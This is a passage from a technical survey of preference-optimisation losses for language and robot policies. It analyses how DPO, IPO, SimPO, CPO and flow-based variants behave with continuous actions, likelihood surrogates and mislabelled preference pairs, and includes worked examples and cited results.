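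A poor reference gives the loser the higher likelihood on many pairs. DPO's weight on these pairs fades early, and IPO stops with the loser still more likely wherever $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is below $-1/(2\tau)$. Reference-free losses should do better here. Losses with a supervised term should too, if the winners are better than what the policy already does.

With a random reference, such as an untrained network, the offset carries no information about quality. If the network assigns nearly equal probability to all outputs, $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is near zero and DPO is nearly a reference-free logistic loss. If small random differences add up over a long trajectory, the offsets become large and arbitrary, which slows training on some pairs and prolongs it on others. In both cases the starting policy is useless, so staying near it has no value, and a loss that depends only on the margin may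 never make good behaviour likely in absolute terms.

A random start can therefore distinguish two explanations. If DPO and IPO do badly because of the reference itself, SimPO should do well, because it has no reference. If they do badly because nothing in their losses raises the winner's likelihood, SimPO should fail too, while CPO, ORPO and the original SLiC-HF should succeed.

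## Theory: what changes when actions are continuous

Tokens have no natural order, so training a model to prefer one token to another sets no direction that would extend to a third. Motor commands do lie on a scale, and a Gaussian policy has one mean per motor in each state, so a comparison between two commands can only push that mean up or down.

### One motor and one pair

Take a policy with a single motor, a fixed standard deviation $s$ of 0.1 and a mean $\mu$ that starts at 0.1. In the same state, the winner $a_w$ is the command 0.2 and the loser $a_l$ is the command 0. When we subtract the two log-densities, the terms in $\mu^2$ cancel:

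$$\Delta_\theta = \frac{a_w - a_l}{s^2}\left(\mu - \frac{a_w + a_l}{2}\right) = 20\mu - 2$$

The starting mean lies halfway between the two commands, so $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is zero and the margin is the same with or without a reference. The margin has a constant slope of 20 in $\mu$, so it keeps growing after the mean passes the winner at 0.2. At $\mu = 0.6$ the margin is 10, five times its value at the winner, but the winner's density has fallen from 2.42 at the start to 0.0013.

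DPO has no finite optimum here, because its loss falls for as long as the margin rises. With $\beta = 0.1$, its gradient weight drops only from 0.50 to 0.45 by the time the mean reaches the winner, so training carries the mean past the winner with little slowing. SimPO has the same problem. IPO stops at its target margin, which puts the mean at 0.2 for a target of 2 and at 0.6 for a target of 10. A hinge loss with a target of 2 has zero gradient once the mean reaches 0.2.

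A target of 2 is right only for this pair, because no single target suits pairs of different widths. The mean would stop at 0.25 if the winner were either 0.4 or 0.1, well short of the first and well past the second. A reference can make this worse, because the margin then becomes $20(\mu - \mu_{\text{ref}})$, which measures how far the mean has moved rather than how close it is to the winner. If the reference already has its mean at 0.2, IPO with a target of 2 moves the policy's mean to 0.3, while a hinge without a reference leaves it at 0.2.

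The overshoot follows from the shape of the policy. DPO treats $\beta \log \rho(a)$ as the reward of an action, and for two Gaussians with equal spread this reward is linear in $a$. It can therefore favour larger or smaller actions, but it cannot peak at a specific value such as 0.2.

A supervised term gives the objective the maximum it lacked. It pulls the mean towards the winner with a force of $100\lambda(\mu - 0.2)$, which grows with distance, whereas the push from a logistic loss never exceeds $20\beta$. CPO therefore always has a finite optimum, at most $0.2\beta/\lambda$ beyond the winner. If the push never fades, the pull has to be strong enough to overcome it. Alfano and colleagues tested LPO, a linear loss that maximises $\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l)$. In this example, LPO has an optimum only when $\lambda > 1$, at $0.2\lambda/(\lambda - 1)$.

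| Loss | Where the mean comes to rest | Winner's density there |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, SimPO | Nowhere | Tends to 0 |
| IPO, target 2 | 0.2 | 3.99 |
| IPO, target 10 | 0.6 | 0.0013 |
| Hinge, target 2 | 0.2 | 3.99 |
| CPO, $\beta = \lambda = 1$ | 0.217 | 3.93 |
| LPO, $\lambda = 2$ | 0.4 | 0.54 |

In real training, losing commands can lie on both sides of a good one, and the pairs then balance each other. If 0.2 beats both 0 and 0.4, for example, DPO also has its optimum at 0.2. Overshoot is therefore mainly a risk when losers differ from winners in a consistent direction, as they may when one agent produced all the winners and another all the losers.

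Many policies also learn their spread $s$. Once the mean $\mu$ has passed the midpoint, shrinking the spread alone raises the margin. At $\mu = 0.11$, reducing $s$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the margin from 0.2 to 20 but lowers the winner's log-density from about 1 to −37, because the policy concentrates on commands barely better than the midpoint.

Two trajectories usually visit different states after their first step, so the network can set a separate mean for each. The winner's log-density still has a maximum, but the loser's can fall without limit, and its gradient pushes the mean away from the loser more strongly as the distance between them grows.

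As the margin between winner and loser grows without limit, a softmax over tokens approaches certainty about the winner, whereas a Gaussian's motor command also grows without limit. OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that *CrossVLA* (Liu, 2026) uses for comparison, divides each of seven action dimensions into 256 bins and treats each bin as a token. If three bins start with equal scores and training adds 5 to the winner's score and subtracts 5 from the loser's, the winner's probability rises to 0.993 and the third bin's falls to 0.007. Shared parameters can still move probability to other tokens, as Razin and colleagues showed, but the loss itself does not reward that shift.

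### Densities above one and trajectories of a thousand steps

Probability densities can exceed 1. For example, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a density of 3.99 at its mean. This is a problem for ORPO, which uses the logarithm of the odds $p/(1-p)$. The odds are infinite at $p = 1$ and negative above it, so their logarithm is undefined. Densities also depend on the unit of measurement, so 3.99 per radian is 0.07 per degree. For trajectories of equal length, the conversion factor cancels from every loss that uses only a difference of log-likelihoods, and it adds only a constant to a supervised term. It does not cancel from the odds, so changing the units of the motor commands can change how ORPO behaves.

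Alfano and colleagues search a family of functions for new losses. In this family, the log-odds function first clips its input to between 0 and 1. Clipping prevents negative odds, but it turns any density above 1 into exactly 1, where the odds are infinite, so the computation needs a further numerical limit.

The problem may not have arisen in their experiments, since they report that the losses their search found received log-values between about −14 and −8. In that range the odds almost equal the likelihood, so ORPO is practically CPO with a different balance between its two terms. If the ORPO baseline received values on the same scale, its results on the robot are little evidence of how using odds affects training.

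That range is also surprisingly narrow for totals over 1,000 steps. When a Gaussian policy samples its own actions, each motor command adds random variation to the log-likelihood, so the total over 8,000 commands has a standard deviation of about 63 nats (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm). The values may therefore be averages over time steps, although the published formulas for most of the losses don't include averaging.

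A loss can behave very differently depending on whether it receives totals or averages over steps. A change of 0.1 nats per step, barely noticeable in one action, adds up to 100 nats over 1,000 steps. With $\beta = 1$, the logistic weight is about $10^{-44}$ at a margin of 100 and 1 at a margin of −100, so the loss gives full weight to pairs in the wrong order and almost none to the rest. With $\beta = 0.001$, the weight at a margin of 100 is 0.48, so a value of $\beta$ copied from text can be wrong by orders of magnitude. SimPO corrects for this automatically by dividing by length.

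IPO has the opposite difficulty. A target of 5 spread over 1,000 steps allows an average change of only 0.005 nats per step. Raising that average to 0.1 nats per step requires $\tau = 0.005$.

The reference is also much more useful for long trajectories than for short ones. If a policy samples both trajectories in a pair, $\Delta_\theta$ has a standard deviation of about 89 nats from chance alone. A reference-free logistic loss on total log-probabilities therefore starts with nearly all pairs saturated, about half at full weight and half at zero, for reasons unrelated to quality. DPO subtracts the same random amount through $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$, so every pair starts at a weight of 0.5.

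One way to avoid saturation is to compare shorter stretches. In *RoDiF*, Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026) apply a separate logistic loss at each control step and add up the losses. This assumes that every action in the preferred trajectory is probably better than the action at the same step of the other one. The assumption is doubtful when two runs differ only in one bad grasp, and after the first step the paired actions usually belong to different states. In *FlowPRO*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that whole-trajectory losses constrain only the sum over steps, which dilutes the signal for each state. Where they can, they construct a preferred and a rejected action for the same state, but they have to synthesise some of the preferred actions by interpolation.

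### Substitutes for the likelihood

A flow policy has an exact log-likelihood, but it is expensive. Let flow time $t$ run from 0 at the action to 1 at pure noise. Starting from the action $a$, follow the velocity field $v_\theta$ along a path $z_t$ until it reaches noise at $z_1$. Then

$$\log \pi_\theta(a) = \log \mathcal{N}(z_1; 0, I) + \int_0^1 \nabla \cdot v_\theta(z_t, t)\, dt$$

The first term is the log-density of the noise. The integral adds up the divergence of the velocity field, which measures how fast neighbouring paths spread apart. Computing the divergence exactly takes one derivative for every number in the action. The policy for Wu and colleagues' two-armed robot outputs 50 time steps at once with 20 numbers each, so an action has 1,000 numbers. With ten integration steps, one exact likelihood takes 10,000 derivatives, and DPO needs four likelihoods per pair. Random estimates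 of the divergence take less computation but are noisy, and training would still have to differentiate through the whole calculation.

An action's likelihood is hard to compute under a diffusion policy that adds fresh randomness at each step, because many sequences of intermediate values lead to the same action and the likelihood is an integral over all of them.

Diffusion-DPO, a method from image generation, replaces the log-likelihood with the denoising error. It mixes a recorded output with random noise at a random time and measures the squared error of the network's guess at the noise. With suitable weights over time, the average error gives the evidence lower bound, which never exceeds the true log-likelihood. The substitute leaves out the gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood, and this gap can differ between winner and loser and change during training.

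Flow-DPO uses the flow-matching error in the same way. The noised action is $z_t = (1-t)a + t\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the correct velocity along this line is $\epsilon - a$:

$$\ell_\theta(a) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\big\|v_\theta(z_t, t) - (\epsilon - a)\big\|^2$$

A small error means that the network already tends to carry noise to this action. The surrogate margin is the improvement over the reference on the winner minus the improvement on the loser:

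$$\hat m = \big[\ell_{\text{ref}}(a_w) - \ell_\theta(a_w)\big] - \big[\ell_{\text{ref}}(a_l) - \ell_\theta(a_l)\big]$$

Implementations differ in how they estimate the average. Liu uses four evenly spaced flow times, each with a small random shift, and treats the weighting factor that links error to likelihood as part of $\beta$. This factor depends on the flow time and the action, so a single constant can only approximate it. *DEFLECT* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws one flow time and one noise sample and reuses them for the winner and loser under both the policy and the reference. Sharing the draw removes some of the random variation from the comparison. However, *DEFLECT* still applies the logistic loss to a single noisy margin, and because this loss is convex, its average over draws is at least as large as its value at the average margin.

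Vatsa and colleagues avoid the error surrogate by treating the denoising steps as part of the decision process. In their diffusion policy, every step from $a^k$ to $a^{k-1}$ is a draw from a Gaussian whose mean the network determines. The log-probability of a complete sequence of $K$ steps is therefore a sum of terms with simple formulas:

$$\log \pi_\theta(a^{K-1}, \dots, a^0 \mid a^K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_\theta(a^{k-1} \mid a^k)$$

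The margin is the difference between two such sums, with the reference subtracted. They argue that this avoids the bias of methods based on the lower bound. The sum is exact for the path the sampler took, but computing the likelihood of the final action would require summing over all the paths that lead to it. The method also needs a record of the intermediate values, which a human demonstration does not provide, and random denoising steps, which a deterministic flow does not have.

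| Quantity | What it approximates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising error | A lower bound on the log-likelihood | The gap between bound and likelihood |
| Flow-matching error | The negative log-likelihood, up to a constant | Residual terms that change with the policy |
| Product of denoising-step probabilities | Nothing: it is exact for one path | All other paths to the same action |

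### How far the flow-matching error is from a likelihood

The residual terms have an exact form. Han, Sun and Lin (2026), in *When Can Conditional Flow Matching Replace Pointwise Negative Log-Likelihood?*, start the calculation slightly above flow time zero, to avoid an infinity there, and split the negative log-likelihood into four parts:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(a) = H + J_w(a) + G_w(a) + B(a)$$

$H$ is a constant that does not depend on the policy. $J_w$ is the flow-matching error with a weight $w(t)$ on each flow time. $B$ corrects for the late start and vanishes as the starting time approaches zero. $G_w$, the important omission, depends on the policy's score, which is the gradient of its log-density. It is zero when the error in the score equals $w(t)$ times the error in the velocity at every point, but training a velocity field does not enforce this relation.

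The relation does hold if the network has perfectly learned a fixed data distribution and the weight is $w(t) = (1-t)/t$. Ordinary flow matching weights all times equally. Han and colleagues tested both weightings against known likelihoods. With equal weights, the average error was 0.80 nats in one dimension, 1.29 in two and 19.4 in 32. The corrected weight reduced these errors to 0.22, 0.38 and 3.01. Robot actions can have many more than 32 dimensions, and preference training moves the policy away from the optimum where the correction is valid.

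DPO uses differences between errors, but the residuals do not always cancel, as a two-dimensional example shows. One policy is a flow that turns noise into a circular Gaussian cloud, and the other adds a rotation of strength $c$ to the flow's velocity field. Rotating a circular cloud leaves it unchanged, so both policies give every action the same density and the true log-ratio is zero. Yet the corrected surrogate at the centre of the cloud is close to $-c^2/3$. With $c = 3$, that would correspond to the action becoming about 20 times less likely.

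An inaccurate surrogate can still be useful. In online reinforcement learning with surrogate ratios, Han and colleagues reached average rewards of 0.995, 0.981 and 0.910 in 1, 2 and 32 dimensions, even though the log-ratios were off by an average of 7.9, 1.6 and 1,383 nats, respectively. Training was most stable when they updated the reference regularly. When they kept it fixed at the starting checkpoint, no configuration reached a reward of 0.9. DPO normally keeps its reference fixed, but this comparison comes from online training and may not apply to training on a fixed set of pairs.

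### Raising the margin by spoiling the loser

Squared error has a minimum of zero but no maximum, so the winner can contribute at most $\ell_{\text{ref}}(a_w)$ to the surrogate margin, while the loser's contribution has no upper limit. Suppose the reference has an error of 1 on both actions. If training raises the winner's error to 1.2 and the loser's to 5, the margin is $-0.2 + 4 = 3.8$. This large margin lowers the loss, even though the policy has become worse at producing the winner.

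The denoising error gives only a lower bound on log-likelihood. Reducing the winner's error raises the bound on the winner's log-likelihood. Increasing the loser's error lowers the bound for the loser, but the loser's actual likelihood need not fall. *FlowCPO* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar bound for the flow-matching error, averaged over a dataset and under smoothness assumptions. That bound also supports reducing the error on winners better than it supports increasing the error on losers.

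Near pure noise, the problem takes the same form as in the one-motor example. With shared noise, the noised winner and loser are almost identical there, so the network has to give both nearly the same velocity $v$. The difference between their errors is then

$$\|v - (\epsilon - a_w)\|^2 - \|v - (\epsilon - a_l)\|^2 = 2\,v \cdot (a_w - a_l) + \text{constant}$$

This is again a straight line, so training can lower it indefinitely by changing $v$ in one direction, which moves the generated action towards the winner and then past it. Using the product of denoising-step probabilities does not prevent this, because each step is a Gaussian. After the first step, the two recorded paths contain different intermediate values, and the squared distance between the loser's path and the network's predictions can grow without limit.

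Good outputs often occupy a thin surface, or manifold, within a much larger space, as realistic images do among all possible grids of pixels. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured where generated samples go, and they call it "manifold drift" when samples leave the surface that the pretrained model had learned. They prove that a small training step moves a sample off the surface if the displacement has any component perpendicular to the surface. The theorem covers every loss and does not show that Flow-DPO must produce such a component.

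The test used a curved surface in three dimensions with two preferred bumps and a rejected dip. All methods started from the same flow model and trained for 10,000 steps. A sample counted as on the surface if its height was within 0.15 of the correct value.

| Training | In a preferred region | On the surface | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of winners only | 93.6% | 88.3% | 83.4% |
| Flow-DPO, $\beta = 1$ | 92.0% | 0% | 0% |
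| Flow-DPO, $\beta = 10$ | 76.7% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Flow-DPO, $\beta = 100$ | 43.4% | 88.2% | 37.7% |
| Flow-DPO, $\beta = 1$, with imitation of winners | 91.7% | 88.5% | 82.9% |
| Flow-DPO, $\beta = 1$, with a KL penalty | 51.7% | 87.4% | 45.7% |
| ThermoDPO-weighted, $\beta = 1$ | 92.7% | 92.2% | 87.6% |

With $\beta = 1$, Flow-DPO put 92% of the samples at preferred horizontal positions but none on the surface. A larger $\beta$ keeps samples on the surface because the logistic loss saturates after a tiny change in error, but the policy learns much less of the preference. No tested value of $\beta$ both kept samples on the surface and taught the preference, though imitating only the winners nearly did.

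The same pattern appeared when Han and colleagues trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on pairs of images ranked by how accurately they rendered text. At a standard sampling setting, Flow-DPO raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.70 but lowered a score for composing scenes correctly from 0.63 to 0.46. They suggest that drift may do more harm in a robot than in an image, because the robot has never been trained to perform actions off the surface. Their experiments cover only the toy surface and images.

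### Proposed repairs

The simplest fix is to add an imitation term on good actions, and Zhu and colleagues include one on expert actions. This term limits the winner's error but not the loser's. In Wu and colleagues' robot experiments, the loser's error still grew uncontrollably with such a term.

ThermoDPO, the repair in the drift study, puts the winner's absolute error inside the logarithm of the loss. For one draw of noise and time, the version that its designers tested is

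$$T \log\left(1 + e^{-\hat m/T} + e^{(1-t)^2\,\ell_\theta(a_w)/T}\right)$$

As the temperature $T$, which varies with flow time, approaches zero, the expression becomes the largest of zero, the negative margin and the weighted error on the winner. If the winner's error is large, training can no longer reduce the loss much by increasing the error on the loser. On the image generator, ThermoDPO raised text accuracy to 0.87 and the scene score to 0.65. Its average relative gain over four measures was 16.0%, against 13.8% for Flow-DPO with imitation and 13.1% for imitation alone. At a lower guidance setting, which makes the generator follow the prompt less strictly, ThermoDPO gained 4.7% and Flow-DPO with imitation gained 9.3%, so it is not settled which repair is better.

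Wu and colleagues adapt PRO, the method that adds an artificial output for everything outside the dataset. Two individual actions have zero probability under a continuous density, so the artificial output has probability one under both policy and reference. Its log-ratio is exactly zero, and its terms drop out. With $r(a) = \tfrac{\beta}{2}[\ell_{\text{ref}}(a) - \ell_\theta(a)]$, what remains is

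$$-\log\sigma\big(r(a_w) - r(a_l)\big) - \tfrac12\sum_{a \in \{a_w, a_l\}}\big[\log\sigma(r(a)) + \log\sigma(-r(a))\big]$$

The sum is smallest when both errors equal their reference values, and it penalises movement in either direction. If the two errors could vary freely, the optimum would be at $r(a_w) \approx 0.76$ and $r(a_l) \approx -0.76$, so neither diverges. Wu and colleagues' adaptation of PRO to continuous actions can no longer detect probability moving to unrecorded actions. Only the surrogate errors on the two recorded actions now keep the policy near the reference, with the inaccuracies described above. Wu and colleagues also add an imitation term, because the regulariser does little to move the policy towards the winner.

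FlowCPO removes the subtraction. It keeps a slowly updated copy of the velocity field, $v_{\text{slow}}$, and defines two mirrored fields:

$$v^+ = v_{\text{slow}} + \beta(v_\theta - v_{\text{slow}}), \qquad v^- = v_{\text{slow}} - \beta(v_\theta - v_{\text{slow}})$$

Training minimises the squared error of $v^+$ on the winners plus $\lambda$ times the squared error of $v^-$ on the losers. Moving the mirror image $v^-$ towards a loser moves the policy away from that loser. Suppose $\beta = \lambda = 1$ and the network must give the same velocity $v$ for a winner whose correct velocity is 1 and a loser whose correct velocity is −3. Subtracting the loser's squared error from the winner's, as a simplified Flow-DPO does, gives $-8v - 8$, which has no minimum. With the slow copy at 0, FlowCPO gives $(v-1)^2 + (3-v)^2$, which has its minimum at $v = 2$.

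This minimum is finite, but it always lies 2 beyond the slow copy, so it moves away as the copy follows the policy. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the process settles at about 1.44. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a loss bounded below does not guarantee stable training, and in their experiments training diverged at $\lambda = 10$. It also diverged when they subtracted the loser's error with a weight of 10, and a weight of 1 sharply reduced image quality.

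FlowCPO's advantage depended on where the pairs came from. When the reference model generated them, FlowCPO scored 0.84 on scene composition and 0.87 on text accuracy, compared with 0.81 and 0.74 for Flow-DPO. When other models generated them, FlowCPO still had the best composition score, but imitating the winners scored better on several measures of general image quality. Robot datasets can combine the two cases. In Wu and colleagues' data, the policy produced the losers and a human operator demonstrated the corrections.

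## Theory: what mislabelled pairs do to each loss

The calculations so far assumed that the recorded winner is the better output, but often it is not. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that found wrong or ambiguous labels in 20% to 40% of pairs, with both human and language-model raters. *RE-PO* lists annotator mistakes, inconsistent instructions, uneven expertise and careless or hostile raters among the causes. The harm depends on which pairs are mislabelled as well as how many.

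### Random flips, close calls and different rules

In the simplest model, every label has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being flipped. Most of the theory uses this model, and Alfano and colleagues add noise this way in their simulated-robot tests. If careful raters would choose the better output with probability $p$, random flips change the share of labels favouring it to $p + (1-2p)\varepsilon$. For example, a 90% share becomes 74% when 20% of labels are flipped. The better output keeps its majority for any flip rate below one half, but its lead shrinks.

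Errors can also concentrate on pairs of similar quality, and the Bradley-Terry model already accounts for this. It predicts that raters choose the worse output 45% of the time when the reward gap is 0.2 and 5% of the time when the gap is 3. These errors are informative because frequent disagreement shows that the gap is small. Learning such a pair backwards also does little harm, since the two outputs are almost equally good.

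Raters who judge by a different rule from the one the model assumes do more damage. Vatsa and colleagues give an example from robotics in which neither of two stretches of behaviour reaches the goal. Both earn the same total reward, so a model based on reward predicts that a rater will choose between them at random. But a person may consistently prefer the one that moved towards the goal, and that preference is correct even though the model doesn't predict it.

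Pairs can also be mislabelled because the rater follows a bad rule. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, describe a rater who always prefers a newer language model's answers to an older one's. If the newer model is better in 80% of pairs, this rater's error rate is 20%. They prove that one-sided errors have the same effect on the average loss as random flips at the average rate. But the proof does not cover this rater, because it assumes an error rate below one half in each direction, and this rater is wrong every time the older model did better. More labels from the same rater will repeat the error, and a policy that can recognise the newer model's style will learn it.

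### Where each loss settles

Suppose many raters label the same pair and a share $\varepsilon$ of them flip it at random. Let $m$ now be the margin of the truly better output over the worse one. The average preference loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,f(m) + \varepsilon\,f(-m)$$

For DPO, the earlier formula for a split vote applies, with $p = 1-\varepsilon$:

$$\beta m = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

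For IPO, the average loss is lowest at $m = (1-2\varepsilon)/(2\tau)$, so flips multiply the target margin by $1-2\varepsilon$. For the hinge, the average loss is still lowest at the threshold as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half. Below the threshold, each extra unit of margin lowers the average loss by $1-\varepsilon$ through the correct labels and raises it by $\varepsilon$ through the wrong ones, which is a net decrease. Above the threshold, only the wrong labels still have a slope, so extra margin raises the average loss.

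| Loss | No flips | 10% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, scaled margin $\beta m$ | No limit | 2.20 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| SimPO with a target of 1, scaled margin | No limit | 3.10 | 1.43 | 0.73 |
| IPO with a target of 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Hinge with a threshold of 1 | 1 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The preference term in CPO behaves as the DPO row describes, except that the margin is measured from zero instead of from the reference. When only two outputs are possible, CPO's supervised term adds nothing new, because imitating the recorded winners gives the worse output a probability of $\varepsilon$ and so produces the same log-ratio as the logistic loss with $\beta = 1$.

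Every number in the table is positive, so each loss still puts the pair in the right order. Flipped labels also give DPO a finite optimum, which it lacks when labels are unanimous. Consider the earlier one-motor example, where the command 0.2 beats 0, with 30% of labels flipped. The mean settles at 0.52 under DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ and at 0.14 under both IPO with a target of 2 and pure imitation. The hinge with a threshold of 2 leaves it at 0.2.

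The hinge loss is stable because it is a straight line between minus the threshold and plus the threshold. Nishimori and colleagues use a more general condition, that $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ equals a constant $K$. The average loss under flips is then $(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon K$, which has its minimum in the same place as the clean loss. The sigmoid loss, $\ell(z) = \sigma(-z)$, meets this condition everywhere, but the logistic and squared losses do not. Its drawback is that it pushes the margin up without limit for a 51% preference as well as for a unanimous one.

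### When each pair has one label

In these calculations, right and wrong labels for the same pair average out. But most datasets have only one label per pair, and a large enough model can fit each label separately. On a flipped pair, DPO then pushes the true margin towards minus infinity, IPO with a target of 5 pushes it to −5, and the hinge loss pushes it to −1 or below. The overall flip rate no longer affects these margins, because a memorised pair has no correct labels to offset the wrong one.

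Label errors still average out to the extent that pairs share parameters. If an update on one pair also changes the margins of similar pairs, the correctly labelled majority can outweigh a flipped label. Results should therefore be close to the table for a small model or a short training run, and further from it for a large model that goes through the data many times.

Liang and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. With the original labels, the model's win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries rose from 49.0% after one pass through the data to 53.6% after two. With 20% of the labels flipped, it fell from 42.4% after one pass to 39.2% after three.

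### The first update on a flipped pair

The reference changes how much weight a flipped pair gets at the start of training. Suppose the starting policy favours the truly better output by 4 nats, the reference is a copy of that policy, and $\beta = 1$. DPO measures the margin relative to the reference, so correct and flipped pairs both start with a margin of zero and a weight of 0.5. A logistic loss without a reference gives a flipped pair a weight of $\sigma(4) = 0.98$ and a correct pair a weight of $\sigma(-4) = 0.02$.

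| Loss | Weight if flipped | Weight if correct | Net push towards the better output, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| Logistic, no reference | 0.98 | 0.02 | −0.28 |
| Hinge with a threshold of 1, no reference | 1 | 0 | −0.30 |

IPO and the normalised SLiC also weight the two pairs equally. Without a reference, the logistic loss starts by weakening the preference the policy has already learned whenever more than 1.8% of labels are wrong. With 30% of labels flipped, it lowers the log-ratio from 4 until it settles at 0.85, while DPO raises it to 4.85.

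DPO weights flipped and correct pairs equally only while the policy matches the reference. Once the true margin reaches 2, a flipped pair has a weight of 0.88 and a correct pair has a weight of 0.12. Liang and colleagues point to this as a way DPO amplifies label errors.

The example suggests that, when training starts from a competent model, mislabelled pairs should do more harm under losses without a reference model than under DPO or IPO. A poor or random reference model should give no such protection. Experiments can test both predictions.

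The prediction is weaker for SimPO because it averages log-probability over length. With $\beta = 2.5$, a lead of 4 nats over 100 tokens gives a scaled margin of 0.1. If the target margin is 1, a flipped pair gets a weight of 0.75 and a correct pair gets 0.71. When 30% of pairs are flipped, the net push therefore still favours the better output.

Results on text are mixed. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained two models on chat data and compared their replies with those of the starting model. When the share of flipped labels rose from 20% to 40%, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate fell from 62.9% to 56.1% under DPO and from 62.8% to 39.0% under SimPO. Mistral-7B's win rate fell by about 10 points under each loss. The flips depended on properties of each pair, such as the length of the replies, so the experiment does not directly test the random-flip calculation.

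### What a supervised term does with a wrong label

When a pair is flipped, a supervised term trains the policy to imitate the worse output. For the earlier policy with a 4-nat lead, assuming each output's log-likelihood can change independently, 30% flips make the reference-free logistic loss lower the better output's log-likelihood by 0.28 per unit of step size and raise the worse one's by the same amount. With a supervised term added at $\lambda = 1$, both log-likelihoods rise, the better output's by 0.42 and the worse one's by 0.58, so the margin still shrinks.

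The difference is larger for a continuous action that the policy has memorised. In the one-motor example, a flipped label makes 0 the recorded winner and 0.2 the recorded loser. DPO and SimPO then push the mean below zero without limit. CPO with $\beta = \lambda = 1$ stops at −0.017, very close to the command of 0 that it wrongly imitates.

The supervised term therefore limits the harm to imitating some losers. The harm is mild if the losers are competent but slower runs, and serious if they are falls. A single bell curve per motor may also average winners and losers, as in the obstacle example. The supervised term also slows learning from correct labels. Vatsa and colleagues suggest that it kept CPO stable on a simulated robot arm but made its behaviour hard to steer.

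### Corrections that use the flip rate

Several methods change the loss to allow for wrong labels, and each needs something from the user that the pairs do not supply.

| Method | Treatment of a doubtful label | What the user must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing (cDPO) | Trains partly on the reversed label | A guess at the flip rate |
| Unbiased correction (rDPO) | Subtracts the reversed label's loss | The actual flip rate |
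| Filtering (ROPO) | Reduces its weight, then may discard it | The share of pairs to discard |
| Flip probability per pair (FA-DPO) | Discounts or reverses it | Features that predict errors |
| Anchoring (ADPO) | Measures change from a reference | A reference that is reliable where the labels are not |
| Voting (RoDiF) | Allows the policy to violate it | An upper limit on the share of wrong labels |

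Label smoothing replaces the DPO loss $\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l)$ with

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)$$

Label smoothing subtracts $\varepsilon$ from the DPO weight, so even a pair with only one label has a finite target, at $\beta m = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. This stops margins from growing without limit, but it adds to the effect of flipped labels instead of removing it. If 30% of labels are flipped and $\varepsilon$ is also 0.3, $\beta m$ settles at 0.32 on average, compared with 0.85 for ordinary DPO.

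Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, reverse the sign of the second term and rescale:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

This loss, averaged over random flips, equals the DPO loss on clean labels. The same construction works for other losses. For IPO, it amounts to dividing the target by $1-2\varepsilon$. At a 30% flip rate, a target of 5 becomes 12.5, and the flips shrink the average back to 5.

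The correction relies entirely on averaging over pairs. It adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to the DPO weight of every pair, including the flipped ones, which is 0.75 at a 30% flip rate. On any single pair, the loss falls without limit as the margin in favour of the recorded label grows, so a model that memorises its labels does worse with the correction than without it. By Chowdhury and colleagues' bound, the number of pairs the correction needs also grows by a factor of about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which is 6 at 30% flips and 25 at 40%.

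Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses on film reviews. They trained a small language model, GPT-2 Large, to continue reviews in a positive tone, and flipped the labels on 40% of its 10,000 training pairs at random. A sentiment classifier then scored its continuations from 0 to 1.

| Loss, 40% flips | Mean score after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| rDPO | 0.99 |
| SLiC, normalised | 0.90 |
| DPO | 0.88 |
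| Label smoothing | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.82 |

DPO on clean labels also scored 0.99. The hinge's lead over IPO and the poor result for smoothing agree with the settling points, though scores varied widely between reviews. The conditions suited the correction because the flips were random and training went through the data only 1.6 times on average, which left little opportunity to memorise.

The correction fails when label flips depend on the pair. Xu and colleagues used reply lengths, likelihoods and the policy's margin to decide which 40% of labels to flip in a chat dataset, then trained Pythia-1B, another small model, on it. On clean test pairs, rDPO picked the better reply 47.7% of the time, which is worse than guessing, compared with 51.9% for plain DPO. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports a similar failure of Dr.DPO, another variant designed for noisy labels, which did worse than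 plain DPO once the rate of length-dependent flips reached 20%.

### Using the policy to judge the labels

Other methods use the policy's own margin as evidence about whether the label is correct. In ROPO, Liang and colleagues add a sigmoid loss to the DPO loss and, in their main experiments, weight it 14 times as heavily. As the scaled margin falls from zero to −4, a pair's gradient weight falls from about 1.0 to 0.31, whereas under DPO it rises from 0.5 to 0.98. After each round of training, ROPO also drops the pairs with the highest loss (20% by default) and builds some replacement pairs from the model's own replies.

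This filtering is difficult when raters only narrowly prefer one option to the other. Liang and colleagues prove that the DPO loss reliably separates a correct pair from a flipped one only if the model's predicted preferences are already near their optimum. When careful raters would agree 60% of the time on both pairs and 30% of labels are flipped, the predictions must be within 4 percentage points of that optimum. In the Reddit experiment, flipped pairs made up about 34% of the fifth of pairs with the highest DPO loss, and 60% of the fifth with the highest ROPO loss.

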